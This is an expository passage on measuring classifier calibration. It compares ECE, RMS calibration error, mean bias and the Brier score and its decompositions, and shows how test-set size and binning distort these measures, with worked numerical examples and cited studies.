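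The grouping loss can also be estimated without choosing regions if each case can have two independent outcomes. If the constant predictor's 0.5 were right for everyone, the event would happen both times in 25 percent of cases. In the invented population it happens both times in 4 percent of the low half and 64 percent of the high half, or 34 percent overall. The excess of 0.09 is exactly the grouping loss. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), which notes that an upper bound on the grouping loss is hard to obtain, trains models to predict such pairs. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) explains that any correlation a model predicts between two independent outcomes of the same input must come from the model's own error. This approach works when several people can label the same image, but not for a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack, because each patient has only one outcome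 for those ten years.

Some evidence suggests that these estimates are useful. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) tested six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets and examined whether further training would improve decisions beyond what recalibration achieved, and by how much. An estimate based on the grouping loss explained about half the variation in this improvement. ECE, RMS calibration error, the Brier score and AUC each explained a tenth or less.

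### The order of the measures

For any classifier, and with all four measures computed from the same gaps,

|mean bias| ≤ ECE ≤ RMS calibration error ≤ largest gap

Let *g* be the calibration gap, *f* − *c(f)*. The proof takes one line for each inequality.

1. Absolute gaps cannot cancel, so ECE is at least the size of the mean bias, with equality when no two gaps have opposite signs.
2. The variance of |*g*| is the average of *g*² minus the square of ECE. A variance is never negative, so RMS calibration error is at least as large as ECE. They are equal when |*g*| is the same for every case.
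3. No squared gap exceeds the square of the largest gap, so neither does their average. These are equal, again, when |*g*| is the same for every case.

All four measures equal 0.1 for the shifted predictor, so every equality holds. Only the first equality fails for the stretched predictor, because its mean bias is 0. For the one-sided predictor, only the first equality holds, because its gaps of 0 and 0.2 differ in size.

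The University of Washington note on calibration metrics also defines a squared calibration error without the square root. This error is never larger than ECE, and for the one-sided predictor it is 0.02.

The second step also gives a way to read the two averages together. The square of the RMS calibration error equals the square of ECE plus the variance of the absolute gaps, so the further RMS calibration error is above ECE, the more unevenly the classifier's errors are spread. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) reports both measures, in percentage points, for image classifiers recalibrated in a standard way:

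| Training images | Average absolute gap | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10.9 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.6 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9.0 | 12.0 |

The house-number classifier has the second-lowest average gap but the highest RMS calibration error, so its calibration errors must be concentrated. Since *g*² is never more than |*g*| times the largest gap, the largest gap is at least the squared RMS calibration error divided by ECE, which here is 22.3² / 10.9, or about 46 percentage points. A classifier miscalibrated by 46 points on 24 percent of cases and perfectly calibrated on the rest would have about the same ECE and RMS calibration error.

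### Why square the gaps?

The usual argument for squaring errors is that large errors do disproportionate harm. This is true under a fairly specific assumption about how people use the predictions. Suppose someone acts on a case when its probability exceeds a threshold *t*, which reflects the harm from acting wrongly and from failing to act. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* gives the loss from using *f* in place of *c(f)*. If *t* lies between *f* and *c(f)*, the decision is wrong and the loss is proportional to the distance between *c(f)* and *t*. Otherwise, the decision is the same and there is no loss.

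Suppose that different users have different thresholds, spread evenly from 0 to 1, with equal stakes. Doubling the gap doubles both the number of users who make the wrong decision and the average loss among them. The expected loss is therefore proportional to the squared gap (it is half the square when the constant of proportionality is 1). The one-sided predictor and the shifted predictor have the same ECE, but the expected loss per case is 0.01 for the one-sided predictor and 0.005 for the shifted one.

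The argument fails for a single user with a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the one-sided predictor leads to the same decisions as the exact one, so its gap of 0.2 does no harm. In the hate-speech experiments, which used 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99, the formula for the loss at the user's own threshold explained 88 percent of the variation in how much one recalibration method improved decisions. ECE, RMS calibration error and the largest gap all predicted the improvement very poorly. Squaring is a reasonable default when the use of the predictions is unknown, but a measure based on the user's threshold is better when that threshold is known.

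Another argument for squaring the gaps is that only squared gaps add up with the grouping loss to give the squared distance to the true probability. They are also a component of the Brier score. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* calls the average absolute gap improper because it does not square the differences. Squaring gives RMS calibration error no real advantage in this respect, since the constant predictor ties with the exact one on both measures.

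### What squaring hides

Squaring discards the sign of every gap, as taking absolute values does, so RMS calibration error can't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. This can make published results hard to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues tested image classifiers on clean pictures and on pictures corrupted by damage such as noise and blur. With standard training, the average RMS calibration error rose from 5.7 percent on clean pictures to 23.0 percent on corrupted ones. With Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, it fell from 13.9 to 11.4 percent. A likely explanation is that the Mixup models were underconfident on clean pictures, and corruption brought their accuracy down closer to their confidence rather than improving their judgement. The average signed gap would show whether this is right.

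Rare events are a more serious problem. Lane lists dependence on the scale of the probabilities among the weaknesses of ECE, because when most probabilities are small, most gaps are small too. Squaring makes this worse. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 patients have a 1 percent risk of some disease and the other 100 have a 50 percent risk, and compare two models:

| Model | Prediction for the 900 (risk 0.01) | Prediction for the 100 (risk 0.50) | ECE | RMS calibration error |
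|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.009 | 0.0095 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.003 | 0.0095 |

Model A predicts twice the true risk for nine patients in ten, giving 18 expected cases among them when 9 occur. Model B predicts 53 cases among the remaining tenth when 50 occur. ECE is three times as high for model A, but RMS calibration error is the same for both, because squaring gives a gap of 0.03 nine times the weight of a gap of 0.01. Both measures are below 0.01 for both models, which most readers would take as a sign of excellent calibration. A screening programme that invites everyone above a 1.5 percent risk would invite all 1,000 patients if it used model A, and only the correct 100 if it used model B.

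## How the Brier score combines calibration with other things

The Brier score is the average of (*f* − *y*)² over all cases. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Brier, at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), after more than half a century of controversy over how to judge weather forecasts. He attributed much of the difficulty to disagreement about what scale of goodness to use. His version summed the squared errors over every possible outcome, so with two outcomes it is twice the modern score.

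Calibration is only one of the things that affect the score. Three ways of splitting it show what the others are.

### Calibration and refinement

The oldest split groups the cases by prediction. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, credits it to the meteorologist Frederick Sanders, who published it in 1963. The derivation is the same as for the grouping loss, with the outcome *y* in place of the true probability *q*, and the cross term disappears for the same reason. Only the second squared term changes, to (*c(f)* − *y*)². Among cases with the same prediction, *y* is 1 for a fraction *c(f)* and 0 for the rest, so this term averages *c(f)*(1 − *c(f)*).

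This gives

Brier score = (RMS calibration error)² + refinement

where refinement is the average of *c(f)*(1 − *c(f)*). It is zero if the event happens either always or never at each prediction, and it is largest, at 0.25, if the event happens half the time at every prediction. The predictions affect refinement only through the way they group the cases. Yates gives a deliberately absurd example, an analyst who assigns probabilities of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on to the days when the Dow Jones rises, and 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on to all other days. The refinement term is then a perfect 0, however badly the numbers match the frequencies.

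The meteorologist Allan Murphy took the split further in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). The variance of the outcomes is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It equals the average variance within the groups, which is the refinement, plus the variance of *c(f)* between them. Replacing refinement accordingly gives

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

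Reliability is the squared RMS calibration error, resolution is the variance of *c(f)*, and uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so a forecaster can improve the score only by lowering reliability or raising resolution. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends this kind of decomposition to proper scores in general and shows that better-informed forecasts have better resolution.

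The terminology can be confusing. A perfectly reliable forecaster has a reliability of 0, and the names of the terms vary between authors. Sanders used "resolution" for what is called refinement here. Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, calls the same quantity "sharpness" and uses "refinement" for the variance of the predictions.

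### Strict propriety

The score can also be split using the true probability. Take one case with true probability *q* and prediction *f*. With probability *q* the event happens and the squared error is (1 − *f*)². Otherwise it is *f*². The expected score is therefore

*q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*² = (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Averaging over all cases gives

Brier score = average of (*f* − *q*)² + average of *q*(1 − *q*)

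The last term is the same for every predictor. It comes from chance, and only recording more features can reduce it. The predictor affects only the squared distance between *f* and the true probability *q*, which is zero only if *f* = *q* in every case. This proves that the Brier score is strictly proper.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) explains why this property matters. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70 percent expects the best score by announcing 70 percent, and so has no reason to exaggerate or hedge. The misclassification rate is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls, so 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score.

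They also relate the Brier score to the decisions of users with different thresholds. Suppose a user with threshold *t* incurs a loss of 2*t* for a false alarm and 2(1 − *t*) for a missed event. If the event does not happen, every threshold below the forecast *f* produces a false alarm, and integrating 2*t* from 0 to *f* gives a total loss of *f*². If it does happen, every threshold above *f* produces a miss, and the total loss is (1 − *f*)². The Brier score is thus the average loss to users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

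A strictly proper score can still conflict with some people's idea of a good prediction. Hoessly repeats an example in which an event has a 10 percent chance and two models predict 0 and 25 percent. Their expected Brier scores are 0.1 and 0.1125, so the model that predicts 0 percent scores better, although many people would prefer the other one.

The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, gives an infinite penalty when an event happens after a prediction of 0. This penalty reversed the ranking of two forecasters in the solar flare forecasts for 2016 and 2017 that Dimitriadis and colleagues examined. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but its logarithmic score was infinite because it had ruled out at least one outcome that occurred.

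### Yates's version and signed bias

Neither split contains the sign of an error. Yates's does, at least for the average error. The average of any squared quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean. Applying this to *f* − *y*, and expanding the variance of the difference, gives

Brier score = variance of *y* + variance of *f* + (mean bias)² − 2 × covariance of *f* and *y*

The covariance measures how much predictions and outcomes vary together. It equals the variance of *y* times the difference between the average prediction for events and the average for non-events. Yates considers it central to forecasting skill. The formula doesn't group cases by prediction, so it needs no bins.

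All three formulas give the same scores for the invented population, where the variance of *y* is 0.25 and the average of *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.16:

| Predictor | Squared calibration error + refinement | Squared distance to *q* + chance | Var. of *y* + var. of *f* + squared mean bias − 2 × covariance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 + 0.16 | 0 + 0.16 | 0.25 + 0.09 + 0 − 0.18 | 0.16 |
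| Constant | 0 + 0.25 | 0.09 + 0.16 | 0.25 + 0 + 0 − 0 | 0.25 |
| Shifted | 0.01 + 0.16 | 0.01 + 0.16 | 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 − 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Stretched | 0.01 + 0.16 | 0.01 + 0.16 | 0.25 + 0.16 + 0 − 0.24 | 0.17 |
| One-sided | 0.02 + 0.16 | 0.02 + 0.16 | 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 − 0.24 | 0.18 |

The constant predictor is calibrated but has the worst score. Its refinement of 0.25 is the sum of 0.16 from chance and a grouping loss of 0.09 from merging the two halves.

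The shifted and stretched predictors have the same score and the same first two splits, but they differ in Yates's terms. The shifted predictor's extra 0.01 is entirely squared mean bias. The stretched predictor has no mean bias. Its variance is 0.07 higher than the exact predictor's, but twice its covariance, which is subtracted, is only 0.06 higher, so its score is 0.01 higher. The one-sided predictor has both faults, and each adds 0.01.

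The variance of *f* raises the score, but varying predictions less does not necessarily improve it because, as Yates points out, a forecaster who never varies them also has zero covariance. For a calibrated predictor, the variance of *f* equals the covariance, so the score is the variance of *y* minus the variance of *f*, and more spread in the predictions improves it.

Vieira rearranges Yates's formula so that no term can be negative. With σ for a standard deviation,

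Brier score = (σ of *f* − σ of *y*)² + 2(σ of *f* × σ of *y* − covariance) + (mean bias)²

Vieira's conclusion that a perfect forecast must match the variance of the outcomes is true of a forecast with a Brier score of 0, which predicts every outcome with certainty, but it is poor advice when the outcomes are partly due to chance. The mismatch term is 0.04 for the exact predictor and 0.01 for the stretched one, so an overconfident predictor scores better on this term than the true probabilities do.

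### Three fictitious laboratories

Kohn illustrates the split into calibration and refinement with three invented laboratories that predict the five-year risk that an invented cancer will recur. AgnoSIA assigns every patient a 20 percent risk. The other two sort patients into risk groups.

| Laboratory | Mean bias | Brier score | Squared calibration error | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleakhaus | 0.1467 | 0.1765 | 0.0231 | 0.1534 |
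| PolyANA | −0.0700 | 0.1583 | 0.0050 | 0.1534 |
| AgnoSIA | −0.0033 | 0.1618 | 0.0000 | 0.1618 |

(Kohn prints AgnoSIA's mean bias without the minus sign, which the other figures imply, and gives its Brier score as 0.1620 in a second table.)

Bleakhaus and PolyANA have the same refinement, so their Brier scores differ only because of calibration. The squared mean bias is 0.0215 for Bleakhaus and 0.0049 for PolyANA, which is almost all of the squared calibration error in each case. Bleakhaus's main fault is therefore that its predictions are too high by a similar amount throughout, which is easy to correct.

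AgnoSIA has a better Brier score than Bleakhaus, even though its test doesn't help decide which patients need chemotherapy. After recalibration, Bleakhaus would score 0.1534, which is better than AgnoSIA's score. Someone choosing a laboratory by Brier score alone would reject a useful test with a correctable fault and choose one that gives no information about individual patients.

The square roots of the Brier score and its two parts are related like the sides of a right-angled triangle, with the root Brier score as the longest side. Bleakhaus's root Brier score of 0.42 combines an RMS calibration error of 0.15 with a root refinement of 0.39. The calibration error of 15 percentage points therefore raises the root Brier score by only about 3 points, from 0.39 to 0.42. Kohn prefers the root Brier score to the Brier score itself, but finds comparisons of either not very informative. Kohn recommends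 comparing calibration plots, ROC curves and the net benefit of the resulting decisions.

### Why scores from different datasets are not comparable

When two predictors are scored on the same cases, the chance term is the same for both, so the expected difference between their Brier scores equals the difference between their squared distances to the true probability *q*. This holds even though nobody knows *q*. In a particular test set the worse predictor may still get the better score by luck, but this becomes less likely as the number of cases grows.

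The chance term does not cancel when Brier scores are compared across datasets. Yates imagines two diagnosticians, A and B, with different pools of patients. A scores 0.13 and B scores 0.23, so A looks better. But 10 percent of A's patients had the disease, against 45 percent of B's. Always predicting the base rate would have scored 0.09 for A's patients and 0.2475 for B's, so A did worse than that strategy and B did better.

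Subtracting the base-rate score, as Yates does, is still not enough, because two populations with the same base rate can differ in how predictable their cases are. Hoessly demonstrated this with simulations. Each simulation drew true probabilities from a chosen distribution, drew an outcome for each case from its probability, and scored predictions that were either perfect (*f* = *q*) or wrong by a known amount. Some of the distributions were mathematical curves. Others came from logistic regressions for smoking and osteoporosis fitted to a US health survey. There were 300 or 1,000 cases per run and 5,000 runs per setting. The perfect predictions had these median scores:

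| Source of the true probabilities | Base rate | Score of a constant base-rate prediction | Score of perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| Beta(2,2), a hump centred on 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| Smoking model | 0.26 | 0.194 | 0.168 |
| Osteoporosis model | 0.07 | 0.065 | 0.054 |

Adding 0.1 to every osteoporosis prediction raised the median Brier score only to 0.064. These predictions were badly wrong for a condition that affects 7 percent of people, but their score was far below the 0.168 of the perfect smoking predictions.

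Equal base rates did not solve the problem. With evenly spread probabilities, predictions wrong by up to 0.2 in either direction scored 0.179, which is better than the 0.200 of perfect predictions under Beta(2,2). (The text of Hoessly's 2025 preprint attributes the 0.200 to Beta(5,5), a narrower hump. Its table gives Beta(2,2), which is correct, since the average of *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.200 for Beta(2,2) and 0.227 for Beta(5,5).)

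The chance term explains why several of the beliefs that Hoessly lists are misconceptions. Perfect predictions cannot score 0 if any true probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so people are wrong to take a score of 0 as the mark of a perfect model. On real medical data, a score of 0 is more likely to indicate an error.

Even perfect predictions can score close to a constant base-rate prediction, so people are wrong to dismiss a model for doing so. In the osteoporosis simulation, perfect predictions beat the constant by only about 0.011. With 300 cases and true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, they scored worse than the constant in 6 percent of runs. Hoessly recommends comparing models only within one population, including a constant base-rate prediction in the comparison, and reporting a confidence interval.

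### Errors in one direction and in both

A low Brier score does not necessarily indicate good calibration. Hoessly compared two models using evenly spread true probabilities and 1,000 cases per run. One model added 0.1 to every true probability, while the other added or subtracted 0.1 at random.

| Predictions | Median mean bias | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.166 |
| 0.1 too high | 0.095 | 0.176 |
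| 0.1 too high or too low at random | 0 | 0.176 |

The Brier score is the same for both kinds of error because squaring removes the sign. The mean bias is 0.095 rather than 0.1, as would happen if predictions above 1 were capped at 1.

The two models differ in calibration as well as mean bias. When the second model predicts 0.6, the true probability is 0.5 in half of the cases and 0.7 in the other half, so the event happens 60 percent of the time and the prediction is calibrated. The model's other predictions are also calibrated, except near 0 and 1. If predictions are limited to the range from 0 to 1, the average squared distance to the true probability is about 0.0093 for both models. Squared calibration error makes up about 99 percent of this distance for the first model but only 13 percent for the second, and the rest is grouping loss. Recalibration would therefore remove nearly all of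 the first model's error but little of the second's.

The two kinds of error gave slightly different Brier scores in the osteoporosis simulation, 0.064 and 0.061. The random errors also produced a mean bias of 0.03, probably because most people's risk was below 0.1 and subtracting 0.1 would have made their predictions negative, so the predictions were set to 0 instead.

### What binning does to the split

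Murphy's formula is exact when each group contains a single prediction. If the analyst puts different predictions into one bin, reliability, resolution and uncertainty no longer add up to the Brier score. In 2008, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, worked out what is missing:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance

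The within-bin variance is the variance of the predictions inside each bin, averaged over the bins. The within-bin covariance is twice the covariance between predictions and outcomes inside each bin, averaged the same way. The formula comes from applying the step behind Yates's formula separately in each bin.

Murphy's and Yates's formulas are both special cases of this result. With one bin per distinct prediction, both extra terms are zero, which leaves Murphy's formula. With a single bin for all cases, resolution is zero and reliability is the squared mean bias, which gives Yates's formula.

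The missing terms can be large. Stephenson and colleagues used 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface at points along the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than average. The Brier score was 0.19, but with one bin the three traditional terms added up to 0.25. The missing terms remained substantial with up to five bins.

There are two proposals for where to put the extra terms. Stephenson and colleagues add them to resolution, and find that the result depends much less on the number of bins. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, puts them into reliability. He defines each term as a difference between the scores of three sets of predictions, namely the original ones, recalibrated ones and a constant base rate:

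reliability = score of original − score of recalibrated

resolution = score of constant − score of recalibrated

uncertainty = score of constant

These always add up to the original score, but reliability can be negative if the recalibration is poor. Putting all of the exact predictor's cases into one bin recalibrates every prediction to 0.5, so reliability is 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09. Siegert avoids this by keeping the original predictions whenever recalibration makes the score worse. Both this method and that of Stephenson and colleagues give the exact predictor the correct reliability of 0 and resolution of 0.09.

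With a single bin, both methods give the stretched predictor a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0.08, when the correct values are 0.01 and 0.09. The terms still add up to the right score, but the miscalibration is counted as lower resolution instead of as a reliability error.

### Letting the data choose the bins

The never-decreasing curve that Dimitriadis and colleagues fit to the observed frequencies is the basis of their method, CORP, which stands for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and PAV-based. Fitting such a curve is known as isotonic regression, and PAV, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, is a standard way of doing it:

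1. Sort the cases by prediction and give each distinct prediction its own bin.
2. If the event is more frequent in one bin than in the next bin up, merge the two and compute their joint frequency.
3. Repeat until the frequencies never fall as the predictions rise.

For example, suppose six cases have predictions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The event happens at 0.2 but not at 0.3, so these two cases merge, with a frequency of 1/2. That is still higher than the outcome of 0 at 0.4, so that case joins them and the frequency falls to 1/3. The recalibrated predictions are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

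CORP then uses these predictions to compute the same score differences as Siegert, with the terms named miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. In the example, the Brier score is 0.178 for the original predictions, 0.111 for the recalibrated ones and 0.250 for the constant base rate. Miscalibration is therefore 0.178 − 0.111 = 0.067, discrimination is 0.250 − 0.111 = 0.139, and uncertainty is 0.250. Miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty gives the original score, 0.067 − 0.139 + 0.250 = 0.178.

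Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that miscalibration and discrimination are never negative under any proper score. With the Brier score, these terms equal Murphy's reliability and resolution whenever the observed frequencies rise with the predictions. The method has no settings to adjust, so analysts with the same data get the same numbers.

They applied it to four sets of rain forecasts for the 92 days in Niamey:

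| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather model (ENS) | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Past rainfall frequencies (EPC) | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| ENS after statistical correction (EMOS) | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Purely statistical model (Logistic) | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

ENS, a leading global forecasting system, scored worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, which would have scored 0.244. But its discrimination was the second best of the four, so its poor score was mainly due to poor calibration. The statistical correction removed most of the miscalibration but also some of the discrimination. EMOS and the Logistic forecast were about equally well calibrated, and the Logistic forecast scored better because it separated wet days from dry ones better. The recalibrated forecasts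 look somewhat better in these figures than they should, because the algorithm fits its curve to the same 92 outcomes it then scores.

For contests with many forecasters, Dimitriadis and colleagues plot discrimination against miscalibration, with one point per forecaster and lines that connect equal Brier scores.

CORP assumes that the event becomes no less frequent as the prediction rises. Suppose a predictor with reversed labels gives 0.8 to the low half of the invented population and 0.2 to the high half. Murphy's formula gives a reliability of 0.36 and a resolution of 0.09, because the predictions still separate the halves perfectly. CORP's algorithm merges everything into one bin with a frequency of 0.5, so its miscalibration is 0.27 and its discrimination is 0. Both decompositions give the Brier score of 0.52, but only Murphy's terms show that swapping the two predictions would produce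 the exact predictor.

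## How the size of the test set distorts each measure

The values given so far for the invented population assume unlimited data, but a real test set may have only a few hundred cases. Mean bias and the Brier score are correct on average at any test set size. For ECE and RMS calibration error, chance variation biases the result upward and averaging within bins biases it downward.

### Mean bias and the Brier score

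Mean bias and the Brier score are both averages of a number computed separately for each case. If the cases are a random sample, the expected value of each measure therefore equals its population value, whatever the size of the test set. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Brier score can be estimated without bias even when the evaluator learns only whether each prediction exceeds one randomly chosen threshold.

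The argument requires a fixed classifier. If the test cases helped to train or recalibrate it, its predictions depend on their outcomes, and the score will usually look too good. (The size of the dataset used to fit a recalibration method also matters, but it changes the classifier rather than the measurement.)

An unbiased measure can still be imprecise. For the exact predictor, (*f* − *y*)² is 0.04 in four cases out of five and 0.64 in the fifth, which gives a standard deviation of 0.24. With 100 cases, the standard error of the Brier score is 0.024, more than twice the difference of 0.01 between the exact and shifted predictors. Scoring both predictors on the same 100 cases reduces the standard error of the difference to 0.008, because most of the sampling variation is common to both scores and cancels.

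Transforming an unbiased measure can make it biased. With 100 cases, the exact predictor's mean bias averages 0, but the absolute value of that bias averages about 0.03. Taking the square root of the Brier score has a much smaller effect in the other direction, giving an average of about 0.399 instead of 0.400.

### The noise floor

Even when a classifier is calibrated, chance gaps between its predictions and the observed frequencies raise its ECE and RMS calibration error. To see by how much, suppose a calibrated classifier predicts *p* for all *m* cases in a bin.

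1. The number of events varies by chance. The share of cases in which the event happens, *ȳ*, has an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*.
2. The true gap is zero, so the measured gap *p* − *ȳ* is pure noise. Its square averages *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*.
3. If the other bins are similar, the measured RMS calibration error is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*).
4. For large *m*, the noise follows a bell curve, whose average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. The measured ECE is therefore about 0.8 times the measured RMS calibration error.

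These values are the noise floor. With *p* near 0.5 and bins of equal size, they are:

| Test cases | Bins | Cases per bin | Floor for RMS calibration error | Floor for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.050 | 0.040 |

An ECE of 0.04 on 1,000 cases could thus come from a perfectly calibrated classifier. Ten times as much data cuts the expected ECE of such a classifier to about a third if the number of bins stays the same, but has no effect if the number of bins also grows tenfold.

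Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) use the term "noise floor" and prove a general version of this result in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*. If the bins keep getting narrower while the number of cases in each stays limited, the expected error of a calibrated classifier never falls to zero, however large the test set. Their measure weights bins by width, so its squared floor is the average of *s*(1 − *s*)/*m* over all predictions *s* from 0 to 1. The average of *s*(1 − *s*) is 1/6, so 100 cases per bin give a floor of 0.041 rather than 0.050. Predictions closer to 0 or 1 lower the floor further.

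The floor is especially high when a training method computes calibration error on small batches. With 128 cases in 15 bins, the floor for ECE is about 0.14 when *p* is near 0.5. Roelofs and colleagues warn that training on uncorrected estimates from batches of fewer than about a thousand cases may be flawed.

### How noise changes a real gap

If the true gap in a bin is *g*, noise adds the same amount to its square as before:

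average measured squared gap = *g*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*

A gap of 0.05 with 100 cases per bin gives 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.005, whose square root is about 0.07. For several true gaps, again with *p* near 0.5 and 100 cases per bin, the measures read approximately as follows:

| True gap in every bin | Measured RMS calibration error | Measured ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| 0.02 | 0.054 | 0.043 |
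| 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.058 |
| 0.10 | 0.112 | 0.101 |

Noise matters most for well-calibrated classifiers. It barely changes a gap of 0.10, but it makes a gap of 0.02 almost indistinguishable from perfect calibration. This makes recalibration methods harder to test, because they are meant to make the gaps small.

Roelofs and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. With 200 cases, a measured error of 12 percent could correspond to a true error of 5 or 8 percent, depending on how the predictions were distributed. With 5,000 cases, a perfectly calibrated model could still have a measured error of 2 percent.

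### What averaging within a bin hides

Binning also introduces an error that more data cannot remove. Within any bin, the gaps satisfy

average squared gap = (average gap)² + variance of the gaps

A binned measure uses only the average gap in each bin, so it leaves out the variance of the gap within the bin. Kumar and colleagues use this idea to prove that binning never overstates the error when data are unlimited. It follows that, with unlimited data, splitting a bin in two cannot lower the measured error. Their proof uses Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of convex functions, and also covers ECE.

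In their extreme example, the binned error is 0 but the true error is at least 0.49. All the predictions lie between 0.49 and 0.51. In each bin, the event always happens for the lower predictions and never for the higher ones. The dividing point makes the share of events equal to the bin's average prediction, so the binned gap is zero. But at any single prediction the observed frequency is 0 or 1, so every individual gap is at least 0.49.

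The construction works for any set of bins fixed in advance, even a million. No sensible classifier behaves like this, because the event would have to become less likely as the prediction rises within each bin.

On real data the effect is smaller. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated VGG16, an image classifier with 64.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet, with 20,000 images. They used 5,000 images to choose bins with equal numbers of cases and 25,000 to measure its calibration error. The measured error was about 0.02 with the usual 15 bins and increased with the number of bins, as did ECE. On CIFAR-10, where only 8,000 images were available for measurement, the ECE results were inconclusive.

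Using more bins also adds noise, so an increase like this does not prove that wide bins were hiding gaps. With 25,000 images, the noise floor for RMS calibration error is at most 0.012 with 15 bins but could be as high as 0.032 with 100. Some of the increase in an uncorrected measure would therefore be noise.

### Choosing the number of bins

Few bins hide gaps and many bins add noise, so the best number lies in between. For *M* bins and *N* cases, Plaud and colleagues cite a bound on the average squared error of ECE as an estimate of the true value. Apart from constant factors, it is

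*M*/*N* + 1/*M*²

The first term comes from noise and the second from averaging within bins. They balance when the number of bins, *M*, is about the cube root of the number of cases, *N*, which suggests roughly 10 bins for 1,000 cases and 100 bins for a million. By this rule, doubling the test set increases the number of bins by only about a quarter.

The constants depend on the classifier, so the cube root is only a rough guide. Lane describes an experiment in which Kängsepp and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the number of bins for 5,000 cases. The best number was 14, and the cube root of 5,000 is about 17.

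### Subtracting the noise

Noise adds *p*(1 − *p*)/*m* to the squared gap on average, so an analyst can estimate this amount and subtract it. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, point out that the standard estimates of the score's components are biased. Bröcker (2012), in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, also studies how to estimate these components from a finite sample. The correction that Kumar and colleagues credit to both papers is

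corrected squared gap = (*f* − *ȳ*)² − *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)/(*m* − 1)

The divisor is *m* − 1 because *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*) is slightly smaller than *p*(1 − *p*) on average. Its expected value is *p*(1 − *p*) times (*m* − 1)/*m*, so dividing it by *m* − 1 gives an estimate with expected value exactly *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*.

Suppose 100 cases each have a predicted probability of 0.50 and the event happens in 57 of them. The squared gap is 0.0049, and subtracting the correction of 0.0025 leaves 0.0024. The square root falls from 0.07 to 0.049.

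The same algebra shows why the Brier score can be unbiased when its components are not. The average of *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*) estimates refinement, but on average it is too low by *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Squared calibration error is too high by the same amount, so the two errors cancel in the sum. A small test set therefore tends to make a classifier look worse calibrated and better at separating cases than it is, without changing its expected Brier score.

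The corrected value can be negative. If the event happens in 52 of the 100 cases, the squared gap is 0.0004 and the corrected value is −0.0021. For a calibrated classifier, the corrected values must average zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. Replacing a negative total with 0 makes it easier to report but brings back some upward bias.

Subtracting the noise does not recover the gaps that wide bins average out. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) studies the bias that remains in a similar corrected estimator. This bias shrinks as the number of bins grows, and shrinks faster when the observed frequency changes smoothly with the prediction.

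### Why absolute gaps are harder to correct

The amount that noise adds to an absolute gap depends on the size of the true gap, whereas the amount it adds to a squared gap does not. In the table above, noise adds 0.040 to ECE when the true gap is 0, 0.008 when it is 0.05, and 0.001 when it is 0.10. An analyst would therefore need to know the true gap to know how much to subtract from ECE.

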